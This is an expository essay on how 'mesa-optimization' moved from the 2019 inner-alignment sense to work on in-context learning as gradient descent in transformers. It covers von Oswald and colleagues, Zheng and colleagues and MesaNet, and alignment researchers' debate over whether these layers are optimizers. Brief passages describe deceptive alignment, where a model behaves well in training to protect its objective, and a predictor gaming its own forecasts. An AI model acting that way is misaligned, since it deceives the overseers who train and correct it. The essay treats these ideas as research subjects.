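Suspicion about the fit is harder to dismiss, since von Oswald and colleagues came up with GD++ after seeing plain gradient descent fail. But they offered some independent support by reading the values of $\gamma$ off the matrices of trained two-layer networks. They got 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029 for prompts of 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples. These were close to the values that, by their calculation, would even out the slopes best, a match there would be no reason to expect if $\gamma$ were an arbitrary fitting parameter.

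### Softmax, hidden layers and separate tokens

The transformers in actual use apply a softmax to their attention scores, and here the match is looser. A single softmax attention layer with one head could not reach the loss of one gradient step, however von Oswald and colleagues tuned it. They explained this with an approximation. For small scores, the exponential in the softmax is roughly

$$e^{k_i^{\top}q} \approx 1 + k_i^{\top}q ,$$

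so each weight contains the dot product that gradient descent needs plus an unwanted constant. A second head can subtract the constant. When they trained a layer with two heads, its performance improved sharply, and the two sets of matrices did largely cancel in the places where the explanation requires it. A gap to gradient descent remained all the same. Layer normalization, another standard component, which rescales the vectors between layers, also made the match worse.

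Real transformers alternate attention with small conventional networks, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, that process each position separately. Linear attention alone can only fit linear functions of its inputs. An MLP placed before it can turn those inputs into features, and a linear function of the features can be nonlinear in the original inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves of varying height and phase, with 10 points from a wave in each prompt. They compared a transformer made of an MLP and one linear attention layer with an MLP trained so that a single gradient step on its output layer would fit the wave. The two models produced similar curves both before and after the attention layer or gradient step. The way their predictions changed with the query agreed well but not completely.

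In all these experiments, each example's input and output arrived together in one vector, but in a text, a question and its answer stand at different positions. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an attention layer can first copy each output next to its input, and then trained a two-layer network on prompts that kept them separate. It reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, after about ten times as much training. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer's output vectors became sensitive to their neighbors in the prompt, as would be expected if the first layer learned to copy and the second then took the gradient step. Training worked only with a softmax in the first layer, so softmax seems to help with the copying, even though it makes the gradient step less accurate.

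### How much can a linear layer show?

Blaine had hoped to learn how GPT learns from examples and was disappointed. In the post, which also circulates under the title *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, Blaine called the one-layer result neat, but the post's main objection applies to that result too. A linear model is still linear after one gradient step, so it gets from query to prediction with a single matrix multiplication. A linear attention layer also multiplies the query by a matrix. Blaine argued that once one notices that both are linear, it is almost a given that the layer can represent the gradient step. Blaine was also drawing on experience in perception for self-driving cars, where a team had tried to replace ordinary attention with published linear versions and could not get them to work even on toy problems.

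*In-Context Learning Behaves as a Greedy Layer-Wise Gradient Descent Algorithm* makes the objection sharper, although its own purpose is to support the comparison with gradient descent. It shows that a linearized attention layer is equivalent to a gradient step on some dataset, whatever the layer's weights. The algebra is short. A linear attention layer adds $\sum_i v_i(k_i^{\top}q)$. Suppose a linear model should map each key $k_i$ to its value $v_i$, and it starts from zero. One gradient step on the summed squared error (halved, with a learning rate of 1) gives it the weights

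$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top},$$

and applying these to $q$ gives the layer's output. A layer with random matrices passes this test as well. If performing a gradient step on something made a network an optimizer, every linear attention layer would have been one before training began.

The objection does not refute the one-layer result, which is more specific. Unlike a random layer, the trained layer takes its step on the examples in the prompt, with their inputs as keys and their errors as values, and with a learning rate that suits the problems it trained on. The map is also linear only in the query, because the layer computes the matrix that multiplies the query anew for each prompt. But the objection shows that "equivalent to gradient descent" is not very informative without the dataset and the loss, and that the result depends mostly on the comparison with trained matrices.

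Blaine applied a stricter test to the larger models. Two linear models are the same, up to scale, only if their cosine similarity is 1. The similarity stayed below 1, in one case only slightly, for the deeper networks compared with plain gradient descent and for the networks with an MLP or a softmax. Blaine concluded that these networks were not doing gradient descent. This is a fair objection to the claim that they implement the algorithm, but a weaker one to the claim that they approximate it, and von Oswald and colleagues generally used "approximating" or "similar" for networks of this kind.

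Blaine also objected to the task. When a prompt lists some countries with their capitals and then names Germany, a language model has already learned the answer in training and only has to infer that the task is to name the capital. This is close to what Demski had called task location. In a regression prompt, the task is already clear and the prompt contains all the information needed to complete it. Von Oswald and colleagues had also trained their networks specifically to solve such prompts, while GPT-3's developers had trained it to predict text.

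The paper acknowledges much of this. It states that linear attention probably explains only a limited part of a complex process, and that gradient descent may be one of many mechanisms behind in-context learning. The first version called it unreasonable to suppose that gradient descent on linear models accounts for what large transformers can do, which is why MLPs were added. It also stated that the findings covered only small networks and simple regression, and left noisy data for later work.

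Its formal hypothesis is much broader. It is that whenever transformers train on autoregressive tasks, where they predict the next element of a sequence, their in-context learning consists of gradient-based optimization of a loss built from the prompt. The experiments didn't test this directly, since they scored only the prediction for the final query. Later papers studied next-token training and real language models. Von Oswald and colleagues also didn't try to explain some of Garg and colleagues' results. In one, a transformer learned decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the input, from 100 examples in the prompt. Its error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used method for fitting such trees. It isn't obvious how gradient descent on a linear model would account for this result.

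### The word "mesa-optimizer"

Garg and colleagues described their transformers as "encoding learning algorithms", and Akyürek and colleagues wrote about implicit models and learning algorithms. Both papers studied much the same thing without using "mesa-optimization" or any related word in their main text, so the term evidently wasn't needed to present the results.

Von Oswald and colleagues write in their abstract that trained transformers become mesa-optimizers, "i.e. learn models by gradient descent in their ...". In the introduction, they write that transformers trained only to predict correctly discover learning algorithms within their forward computations. They describe this as one example of "this concept of an emergent optimizer within a learned neural network", which they say was recently named "mesa-optimization", citing the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They then present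 their own finding as one possible realization of the concept.

The sentence accurately credits the 2019 paper with the name and with the idea of an optimizer that emerges inside a trained network. But it doesn't mention a mesa-objective, or that such an objective could differ from the one the developers chose. Because "this concept" refers back to the discovery of learning algorithms, a reader who knew only the introduction would think mesa-optimization meant learning to learn, which the 2019 paper had treated as one place where mesa-optimizers might appear. The abstract is even narrower, since its "i.e." ties the word to one particular algorithm.

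In *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning* (2023), a talk given a year after the paper first appeared, von Oswald explained that he and his colleagues had wanted to understand the transformer architecture better, especially its ability to learn from a few examples.

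## How later papers used the word, from hypothesis to network layer

Von Oswald and colleagues had scored their first networks only on the final query of a prompt. In September 2023, much the same group turned to autoregressive training, in which a transformer has to predict every next element of a sequence without labeled questions and answers. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) used the safety term in the title of their paper, *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*. They hypothesized that transformers perform so well because their architecture favors mesa-optimization, which the abstract defines as a learned process in the forward pass that first constructs an internal learning objective and then solves it by optimization.

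### Turning a sequence into a training set

The sequences in the experiments were simple. Each began with a random list of numbers, the first state $s_1$, and a random matrix $W^*$ turned every state into the next, with a little noise added:

$$s_{t+1} = W^* s_t + \epsilon_t .$$

The matrices were orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a state without changing its length. Since each sequence had its own matrix, a transformer could not memorize $W^*$ and had to infer it from the states so far.

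A sequence of this kind supplies its own training examples, because every state is an input whose correct output is the state that follows. If a sequence of single numbers runs 3, 6, 12, the examples are (3, 6) and (6, 12). Doubling fits both, so the next number should be 24. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the transformer implicitly fits a small linear model $W$ to these pairs by reducing the squared error accumulated so far,

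$$L_t(W) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\lVert s_{t'+1} - W s_{t'}\rVert^2 ,$$

and then applies $W$ to the current state to predict the next one. They called $L_t$ the mesa-objective and the training of the transformer itself base-optimization. The transformer's training loss is also a sum of squared errors on the next state, so they noted that the two objectives coincide, except that the mesa-objective is defined for the small model. The 2019 paper had been about the possibility that these two might differ.

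They started with an easy version, in which every position already held both the current state and the previous one. A single trained layer of linear attention matched one gradient step on $L_t$, and the match was perfect once the step used a learned starting point $W_0$ as well as a learned learning rate. Averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones again did not hurt performance. However, one step solves this problem poorly. The layer's error did not even fall steadily as the sequence got longer, which is unsurprising because the gradient sums over all pairs so far while the learning rate stays the same.

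### What the deeper layers do

One might expect six layers to take six gradient steps. But in autoregressive training each position may draw only on earlier positions, since otherwise the network could simply look up the answer. Under this restriction, stacking the one-step layer gives an odd optimizer that should do worse than ordinary gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore worked out a second way in which a deep network could solve the problem, starting from the formula for the best-fitting $W$ (with a small penalty on large weights, whose strength is $1/\lambda$):

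$$\hat{W}_t = \left(\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^{\top}\right)\left(\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'}s_{t'}^{\top} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1}.$$

A single gradient step from zero produces the first bracket. If the earlier layers multiply the current state by the inverse matrix on the right, one gradient step in the last layer gives the least-squares prediction. The layers can approximate the inverse by adding up the terms of a series. For an ordinary number such as 0.5, the series is 1/0.5 = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and the first three terms already add up to 1.75. Preparing the state this way is called preconditioning, and GD++ had done something similar by changing the inputs between steps.

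To check whether training found it, the group examined a network of six linear attention layers. They could replace the 3,200 numbers in each head with a formula that had only 16, and the network worked almost as well when they averaged the formula's weights with the original ones. They admitted that the formula was hard to recognize as an optimization algorithm, so they turned to probing, a less direct method that fits a linear function to a layer's activations to see whether some quantity can be recovered from them. They probed for the next state, which repeated gradient steps should approach, and for the current state multiplied by the inverse matrix, which preconditioning should approach. Both became easier to recover in deeper layers and in longer sequences, and the group concluded that the network combined gradient steps with preconditioning.

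The probe for the next state is weak evidence, since any network that improves its prediction in stages would pass it. The other probe is more specific, because few methods other than least squares would compute the quantity it looks for. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that later layers use it. The group also trained a linear model on the recovered quantity for a single gradient step, which worked much better than a step on the raw states. So the information would help a network that took such a step.

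### Copying, and learning from examples

In the next experiments, von Oswald and colleagues stopped arranging the states in pairs. They gave a standard transformer with seven softmax layers one state per position, so it had to combine neighboring states itself. It learned to do this in its first layer, much as the two-layer network in the earlier paper had. After that layer, the vector at each position depended mostly on the current state and the previous one. In their terms, the first layer constructs the training set and thereby specifies the mesa-objective, which the rest of the network optimizes.

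The weights of the later layers were too hard to interpret, so the evidence here comes only from probes. The preconditioned state became gradually easier to recover through the early layers, while the next state became recoverable rather suddenly in the last layer, as one would expect if the network computes the preconditioned state first and takes its gradient step at the end. Transformers with MLPs and layer normalization gave similar results.

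The copying itself is weaker evidence. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had found it in language models in 2022, as the first half of a mechanism that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeats what came after it. This kind of lookup also requires pairing each element with the one before it. The 2023 paper notes that its theory predicts the copying layers found in small language models, but the simpler lookup account predicts them too.

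A better test was to give the same seven-layer transformer a task it had never seen. Without further training, the group showed it a sequence of regression examples, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, with every $y_i = W^* x_i$. Each new $x$ was random and independent of the preceding $y$. If the network treats every neighboring pair as an example, it should learn from the correct pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ but also be misled by the meaningless pairs $(y_i, x_{i+1})$, which make up almost half. Its error did fall as the examples accumulated, in much the same way as the error of least squares fitted to all the pairs. As with the shared failures of the one-layer network, the errors caused by the meaningless pairs make the comparison more convincing than a good score would have been.

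Placing a specially tuned separator after each pair improved performance considerably, presumably because the network could then tell the pairs apart. A tuned prefix at the start of the prompt helped further with the first few examples. The network could also learn a second task after the first within one prompt, overwriting what it had fitted before. These findings resemble what users of large language models see when they format a prompt well, and the paper offers its transformers as a toy model of in-context learning in general. However, it limits its detailed claims to simple linear prediction tasks and says that solving least-squares problems is unlikely to explain all trained transformers.

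### One paper, several definitions

*Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms* explains the term in three more ways after the two-step definition in its abstract. The introduction describes mesa-optimization as a phenomenon in which minimizing an ordinary prediction loss gives rise to a second, gradient-based algorithm inside the forward pass. In the description of the one-layer construction, the prefix "mesa" is a reminder that the optimization takes place in the activations while the layer's parameters stay fixed. The discussion defines the term as the "discovery or selection of an optimization algorithm through learning". The paper cites Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper for all three.

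These definitions classify the transformers in the experiments the same way, but they would differ on an optimizer that a programmer wrote into the network. It would count as a mesa-optimizer if "mesa" refers only to where the optimization happens, but not if the word means that training discovered the optimizer.

The paper's only remark on safety is also in the discussion. Von Oswald and colleagues declined to comment on the risks people associate with mesa-optimization, but they thought a simple toy model of it might interest safety researchers.

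Von Oswald and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. The workshop abstract kept the two-step definition word for word but left out the original's closing sentence, which had taken early results on language modeling as further support for the hypothesis. They released a revised version in October 2024, and its abstract no longer mentions mesa-optimization. The word remains in the title and in the text, where they use it to stress that the transformer acquires the mechanism in training. Of the meanings in the first version, this is the closest to that of the 2019 paper, which was also about optimizers that training produces.

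### "A popular hypothesis"

By the end of 2024, papers could use the in-context sense without much explanation. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, presented at NeurIPS, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced mesa-optimization as a "popular hypothesis" that transformers learn some algorithms during training. That description would fit almost any trained network, but they immediately made it more specific by saying that running the trained transformer is equivalent to optimizing an inner objective function on the data in its context. On a slide for the conference, in *Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressive Transformers*, Zheng (2024) presented it as a popular hypothesis for explaining in-context learning, and the paper treats it that way throughout.

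Zheng and colleagues wanted to prove when training must reach the solution that some training runs had reached in the 2023 experiments. They studied one layer of linear attention and an even simpler kind of sequence, $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$ without noise, where $W$ is diagonal and its entries are complex numbers of absolute value 1. Each coordinate of $x$ then circles zero at a constant distance and at its own constant speed. They varied the distribution of the first element, $x_1$.

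Their condition on this distribution requires the average of any product to be zero if one coordinate appears in it exactly once, alone or multiplied by powers of up to three others. Some higher averages also have to be finite. The condition holds, for instance, if the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and finite moments. It keeps training from mixing the coordinates. The layer's two relevant matrices start as multiples of the identity, $a_0 I$ and $b_0 I$, and under the condition training changes only the two factors. Zheng and colleagues proved that the product of the factors converges to a fixed value $c$, and that the trained layer takes exactly one gradient step on the squared error over the context, starting from zero. They called the corresponding corollary "Trained transformer as a mesa-optimizer".

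The proof therefore depends on convenient starting weights as well as suitable data. When Zheng and colleagues started from random weights in simulations, training still led to diagonal matrices, but the diagonal entries differed between coordinates. This amounts to a separate learning rate for each coordinate.

The second half of the paper shows how little such an optimizer can do. After a long sequence, the layer's prediction for coordinate $j$ is the correct value multiplied by $c\,r_j^2$, where $r_j$ is the coordinate's distance from zero. The prediction is right only if $c = 1/r_j^2$, but $c$ is the same for every sequence and $r_j$ is not. Training settles on the compromise with the smallest squared error, which for long sequences is

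$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r^4]}{\mathbb{E}[r^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}$$

if the first element follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $r^2$ is $\sigma^2$, so the prediction is on average one fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence. With $\sigma = 1$, a coordinate that starts at 1 gets a prediction of 0.2 times the true value, one that starts at 2 gets 0.8 times, and one that starts at 3 overshoots at 1.8 times. In simulations with 10,000 sequences of length 100, Zheng and colleagues got the predicted factor of one fifth.

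Normally distributed inputs don't cause this problem in the regression prompts of the earlier papers. Each example there has a freshly drawn input, so over a long prompt the average of the squared inputs approaches $\sigma^2$, and one learning rate suits all prompts. In the sequences here, every later term comes from a single random start, $x_1$, and more context doesn't average out that randomness. The layer can recover the sequence if $x_1$ has only one nonzero coordinate, always equal to $c_0$ or $-c_0$ for some fixed number $c_0$, because then the relevant $r$ never varies. Zheng and colleagues conceded that common distributions don't meet this requirement and suggested that deeper or more complex networks would do better, as the six-layer networks of 2023 had.

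They also studied a case that did not meet their condition, with every coordinate of $x_1$ fixed at 1. Training reached plain gradient descent only if they blocked all changes to the off-diagonal weights. When those weights could change, training ended with matrices that mixed the coordinates, and the layer did something closer to a preconditioned gradient step. So even in the most favorable setting available, a single layer of linear attention, the model learns plain gradient descent for some data and a variant of it for other data.

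Zheng and colleagues wrote about the emergence and capability of mesa-optimizers, which would sound alarming if "mesa-optimizer" had its 2019 meaning. By "capability" they meant predicting the next element of a rotating sequence. In their paragraph on limitations and social impact, they wrote that the work was mainly theoretical and that they saw no direct social impact.

### Building the optimizer into the network

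*Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms* had also applied the word to a network layer. If trained transformers need many layers to approximate least squares, one could give them a layer that solves it directly. Von Oswald and colleagues assumed that mesa-optimization is a desirable feature for a model to have, and designed an attention layer called the mesa-layer, in which the optimizer is built in rather than found by training.

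A mesa-layer computes keys, values and queries like any attention layer. At every step it then finds the matrix that best maps all keys so far to their values, again with a small penalty on large weights, and applies that matrix to the current query:

$$\hat{W}_t = \arg\min_W\left\{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert v_i - Wk_i\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert W\rVert^2\right\} = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_ik_i^{\top}\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} k_ik_i^{\top} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1}.$$

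Without the inverse on the right, this is ordinary linear attention. The inverse replaces the learning rate and is recomputed for each prompt. With keys of 1 and 2, values of 2 and 4, and a negligible penalty, the first sum is 10 and the second is 5, so $\hat{W}$ is 2 and a query of 3 gives 6. If the second pair instead has a key of 3 and a value of 6, the sums are 20 and 10, and $\hat{W}$ is again 2. A gradient step would need a different learning rate for each prompt to get both right.

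On the synthetic sequences, a single mesa-layer outperformed the six-layer linear attention network, as expected, because least squares solves this problem optimally. The group also trained small language models on the Pile, a large collection of English text, using softmax attention in the first layer to do the copying and mesa-layers after it. These models always outperformed those with linear attention in place of the mesa-layers. They roughly matched models that used only softmax attention at two layers and came close at four. The paper suggests that mesa-optimization might therefore also be happening in conventional transformers, but acknowledges that the results do not strictly establish this. The inference is weak, because a mesa-layer could improve a network whether or not other networks contain something similar.

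The first mesa-layer was slow because it had to process a sequence in order. It used the Sherman-Morrison formula, from 1950, to update a matrix inverse from one position to the next. Each update takes little computation, but modern chips are fast because they process many positions at once. The method also became numerically unstable if the layer gradually forgot old data. With 400 million weights, the language model took about ten times as long to train as with the later design, and it was about 23% worse on the usual measure when the layer did not forget old data.

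### MesaNet

These figures come from *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025), which set out to fix the problem by keeping the least-squares objective but changing the solver. The layer maintains two running sums, $G$ for the products of values and keys and $H$ for the products of keys with themselves. At each new position it multiplies both sums by a factor between 0 and 1, so that old data gradually fade, then adds the products for the new pair, with a weight that is also between 0 and 1. Its output for a query $q$ is $G(H + \Lambda)^{-1}q$, where $\Lambda$ acts as the penalty. To compute $(H + \Lambda)^{-1}q$, the layer runs the conjugate gradient method, a standard procedure from the 1950s that improves a guess step by step, choosing each direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. Most of the computation in a step has the same form as linear attention, for which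 fast parallel programs already existed. With zero steps, the layer reduces to linear attention with forgetting.

The main models ran 30 solver steps at every position. When the solver was allowed to stop once its error was small enough, it took about nine steps on average, with no loss in performance. The number varied considerably between heads. Each head has its own keys and values, and so its own regression problem, and in each layer one or two heads had problems that became harder as the text went on. This finding appears in the paper under the heading "Mesa objectives differ widely across heads and layers". By this point, a mesa-objective is a technical property of an attention head, and a single model has many of them.

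The group trained models with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion weights on SlimPajama, a large text collection. It compared them with transformers and with other recurrent designs such as Mamba2 and DeltaNet, which also compress the past into a fixed-size memory. The models in each comparison had the same overall architecture, training data and number of weights, and the group tuned the learning rate separately for each model. The table gives some results for the largest models after training on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Higher is better in every column except perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token.

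| Model | Perplexity on government reports | Reasoning that needs long context | Recall from the text | Word unscrambling with 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 10.42 | 41.6 | 37.7 | 4.2 |
| DeltaNet | 10.02 | 43.9 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| MesaNet | 9.80 | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer | 9.69 | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

MesaNet leads the other two recurrent models in every column. It also beats the transformer at unscrambling words, a task that depends on learning from the examples in the prompt, but the transformer stays ahead in translation from examples. The group separated out the reasoning tests that need long context because many popular common-sense tests are a poor measure of how well a model uses its context. On those tests, a transformer that could see only the last four tokens scored about as well as the other models.

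The gap in recall is large. A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens and can look up any of them. A mesa-layer has to fit them all with one matrix per head. Since its keys were 128 numbers long, that matrix can reproduce at most 128 arbitrary pairs exactly, while the sequences were 2,048 tokens long. Beyond that limit, even a perfect least-squares solution gives only the best possible approximation. Relatedly, MesaNet and the transformer had similar average perplexity, but MesaNet predicted the early part of a text better, including some way past the 512th token, and the later part worse. The layer also takes a lot of compute to run, roughly in proportion to the number of solver steps, which the group named as its biggest shortcoming.

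MesaNet still cites the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, in one sentence of the discussion. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote there that their approach relates to mesa-optimization because training discovers the objectives that the layer optimizes, "though not the optimizers themselves". This is accurate, since training sets the matrices that produce the keys and values, which determine each regression problem, while the group coded the conjugate gradient solver by hand.

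### Test-time training, a rival name

MesaNet's subtitle, *Sequence Modeling by Locally Optimal Test-Time Training*, doesn't explain "Mesa" but calls the same operation "test-time training". A test-time training layer contains a small inner model and trains it on the input while the network runs. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) distinguishes the weights that developers train once from the "fast weights", which the layer computes anew for each sequence by gradient descent. Designers can choose the training loss and the inner model, which may be a single matrix or a small network.

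Many existing layers are special cases. Suppose the inner model is a matrix $\Phi$ and the layer takes one gradient step for each new key and value. If the loss is $-v_t^{\top}\Phi k_t$, which is lower when the output points in the direction of the value, the layer is linear attention. If the loss is the squared error $\frac{1}{2}\lVert v_t - \Phi k_t\rVert^2$, the layer is DeltaNet. The mesa-layer also uses the squared error, but it computes the minimum over all pairs so far directly instead of taking one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues present their layer as the optimal member of this family.

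By 2026 this vocabulary was common in work on network design. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, scaled the approach up to a video model with 14 billion weights. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) describes its layer as a single constrained step of test-time training and uses "inner objective" where the 2023 paper had "mesa-objective". *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) still cites both *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms* and MesaNet. But "test-time training" suits designers better, since they build the inner training on purpose and don't need a word for optimizers that emerge on their own. The newer name has critics too. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) objects that one popular form of test-time training, in which the inner model learns to match keys with values, is just linear attention, an already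 familiar method.

The 2019 sense remained in use. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (November 2026) introduces mesa-optimizers as a problem of inner alignment, then discusses deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that training won't change its objective. *Institutional AI* (January 2026), a paper on governance, also begins with the 2019 sense, then cites research on learning in the forward pass as a further development of the same hypothesis.

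## Three readings of the result among alignment researchers

Soon after von Oswald and colleagues posted their paper in December 2022, Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who has worked at the AI safety organizations Redwood Research and METR, summarized it on a forum for the field. David Dalrymple, who writes there as davidad and had commented on drafts of the 2019 paper, thought readers skimming the summary could miss the main point, that "this is strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Chan added the sentence to his post. One reader immediately objected that these optimizers were not the dangerous kind. Nostalgebraist, the blogger from the 2020 debate, went further and denied that they were optimizers at all.

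### The case that the definition fits

Chan defended Dalrymple's use of the word by quoting the 2019 definitions. He argued that gradient descent is an optimization algorithm and that these transformers use it to optimize a particular objective, the squared error on the examples in the prompt. The training procedure, which everyone agrees is an optimizer, does something very similar to the transformer's own weights.

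The worked example from the 2022 paper's construction fits this description well. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, the small model's loss falls from 5 to 1.25 after one layer and to about 0.31 after two. Training can find layers that do this without anyone programming them to.

A footnote by Hubinger and colleagues helps Chan's case because it includes gradient descent inside a network among their original examples. To illustrate what an optimizing network might look like, they mention Universal Planning Networks, which run gradient descent on a plan. That system's designers had built in the descent, but Hubinger and colleagues thought a network might learn the whole arrangement, including the internal optimization steps, and cited experiments in which recurrent networks had learned optimization algorithms.

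The weak point is the word "search". By the 2019 definition, an optimizer searches a space for high-scoring elements, but a gradient step computes a direction and moves that way without comparing candidates. If this means the attention layer isn't an optimizer, then neither is ordinary training by gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues count as a search through possible weights. Other alignment researchers had already complained about this part of the definition. Richard Ngo argued that it isn't obvious what internal search means for networks trained by small local changes, and Tom Everitt wanted discussions of inner alignment to include systems that do no internal search.

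Chan was less excited about the label than Dalrymple was. He thought one could group the paper with RL² and more recent work on transformers that learn reinforcement learning tasks in context, which in his view also showed mesa-optimization. Hubinger had refused in 2020 to count such results as evidence, because they showed nothing about the networks' internal structure. Chan was more interested in the 2022 paper's analysis of that structure, although he thought its claim to a mechanistic understanding went too far, since it had established the mechanism only for a single layer of attention.

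Von Oswald replied in the thread that the claim held only for networks made of attention alone and that he tried to limit it to the simple problems in the paper. He was looking for a way to test the hypothesis in pretrained models. He didn't address the dispute over the word, and in his talk a year later he still presented next-token prediction as a gradient-based mesa-optimizer.

### Most functions are safe to optimize

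The reader who objected to Dalrymple's headline granted that an optimization process was running inside the network. But much of what alignment researchers say about optimizers depends on what they optimize. One example is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and influence. This idea applies to optimizers the reader called consequentialist, which predict how their possible outputs would affect the world and grade them by those effects, but not to optimizers whose objective is unrelated to such effects.

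The reader gave the function $(x^2-2)^2$ as an example of something a model might harmlessly optimize. It is lowest where $x^2 = 2$, so gradient descent on it is just a way to calculate the square root of 2. Starting from 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step already reaches 1.4. A network that did this would give nobody reason to worry, even though it would be running an optimization algorithm on an objective.

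The attention layer's objective is similar in this respect. Suppose a shop uses the layer to predict sales and orders its stock accordingly, so that each prediction influences later sales. A consequentialist predictor might gain by predicting low sales, since the shop would then order little and sell little, making the prediction accurate. The attention layer can't do this, because it calculates its prediction only from the query and the examples already in the prompt. Given (1, 2) and (2, 4), it predicts 3 for an input of 3 whatever the shop does with the answer.

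Chan replied that it would be a bad idea to reserve the term "optimizer" for power-seeking consequentialist agents, since even the training procedure would not qualify. The reader had not proposed this, and answered that these things were indeed optimizers but that "most functions are perfectly safe to optimize". They therefore disagreed about whether it matters that something is an optimizer, rather than about the definition.

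The 2019 paper gives this view a good deal of support. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world". They feared a coherent but unsafe objective because they assumed that a system that searches would have a coherent one, though they admitted in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Minimizing squared error on a prompt is a coherent objective, but it is hard to see how pursuing it could be unsafe. In a February 2021 interview with AXRP, Hubinger described the mesa-objective as "the actual objective that your model might end up pursuing". The attention layer can be said to pursue a good fit only in a very weak sense.

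The reader also made a broader claim, which is easier to dispute. The reader argued that if training never evaluates what different policies do in the real world, it probably produces a model that mimics its training data rather than one that searches for new and powerful policies. Such a model can be useful but is unlikely to be dangerous unless someone combines it with a separate optimizing process.

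Some training data comes from people, who plan and act with consequences in mind. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a model might be able to predict human behavior only by running something like human judgment, including motives of its own for preferring some choices to others. A model that can reason about optimization in this way might reuse the same machinery for its own outputs, so a harmless training objective would not guarantee a harmless mesa-objective. This argument concerns what might happen in more capable models. The 2022 experiments don't test it, because their networks learned from random linear functions and sine waves rather than from data produced by people.

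### A fixed formula

According to Nostalgebraist, these transformers don't explicitly represent their objective, which the definition requires of an optimizer. Chan had quoted this part of the definition but not examined it.

The argument depends on a difference between two kinds of program. One kind takes a function and works out its derivative. Software for training neural networks does this when it derives the gradient of a loss that a developer has written down. To use absolute error instead of squared error, the developer only has to change one line. The other kind of program computes one particular function that happens to be the derivative of another. For example, a program that doubles its input computes the derivative of $x^2$, but it contains neither $x^2$ nor any rule for taking derivatives.

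Nostalgebraist classed the attention layer with the doubling program. The layer's output happens to match a gradient step on the squared error, but the layer never squares an error or adds up a loss, and it has no procedure for finding the gradient of any other function. This answers Chan's comparison with the training procedure, because the layer, unlike training software, doesn't keep the loss separate from the method of reducing it.

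The same numbers as before show what it would take to give the layer another objective. For the absolute error, the loss and the step from a weight of 0 are

$$L_{\text{abs}}(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\lvert w x_i - y_i\rvert, \qquad \Delta w = -\frac{0.2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\operatorname{sign}(w x_i - y_i)\,x_i = 0.1\,(1 + 2) = 0.3 .$$

The weight becomes 0.3, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 0.9, whereas the squared-error step predicts 3. The update now depends only on whether the small model's prediction is too high or too low, not on the size of each error.

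Linear attention cannot compute that sign with any fixed weights, so retraining the layer would not help. It only multiplies and adds, so the layer's output is a polynomial in the numbers in the prompt. If the first example's output rises from 2 to 1,000, the absolute-error step stays the same, because the guess of 0 is still too low. The step must change when that output becomes negative, but a polynomial that is constant over a range of values is constant everywhere. Nostalgebraist had thought that one could probably construct a similar layer for the absolute error. That layer would need a nonlinear component, and by Nostalgebraist's argument it would just be another fixed formula.

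Nostalgebraist argued that the term "optimizer" is vacuous unless it requires the ability to adapt to a new objective. Otherwise, any program would count, because one can always pick a function that is highest when the program does exactly what it does. Hubinger and colleagues had recognized the same problem. They described an objective that gives a system 1 for the actions it takes and 0 for any others, which a bottle cap maximizes perfectly. They required an optimizer to represent its objective internally partly to exclude such cases.

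The charge is too strong for the trained layer, however. Von Oswald and colleagues could specify squared error on the prompt without looking at the layer, so it was not made up afterward to match the layer's behavior. The layer also passed a test that a bottle cap could not, because this loss kept falling when they applied the layer repeatedly in smaller steps. Nostalgebraist accepted that saying the transformers implement gradient descent is not vacuous, provided that "gradient descent on squared error" names one fixed operation and not a general procedure applied to squared error.

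In one sense, the layer also gets a new objective with every prompt. With the examples (1, 5) and (2, 10), the loss is lowest at a weight of 5 instead of 2, and the same matrices take a step from 0 to 2.5. The prompt can therefore determine any objective of the form "squared error on these examples". Editing the prompt can even produce the absolute-error answer, since the layer predicts 0.9 if the outputs 2 and 4 are replaced with 1 and 1, but then the person editing the prompt has worked out the signs of the errors, not the layer.

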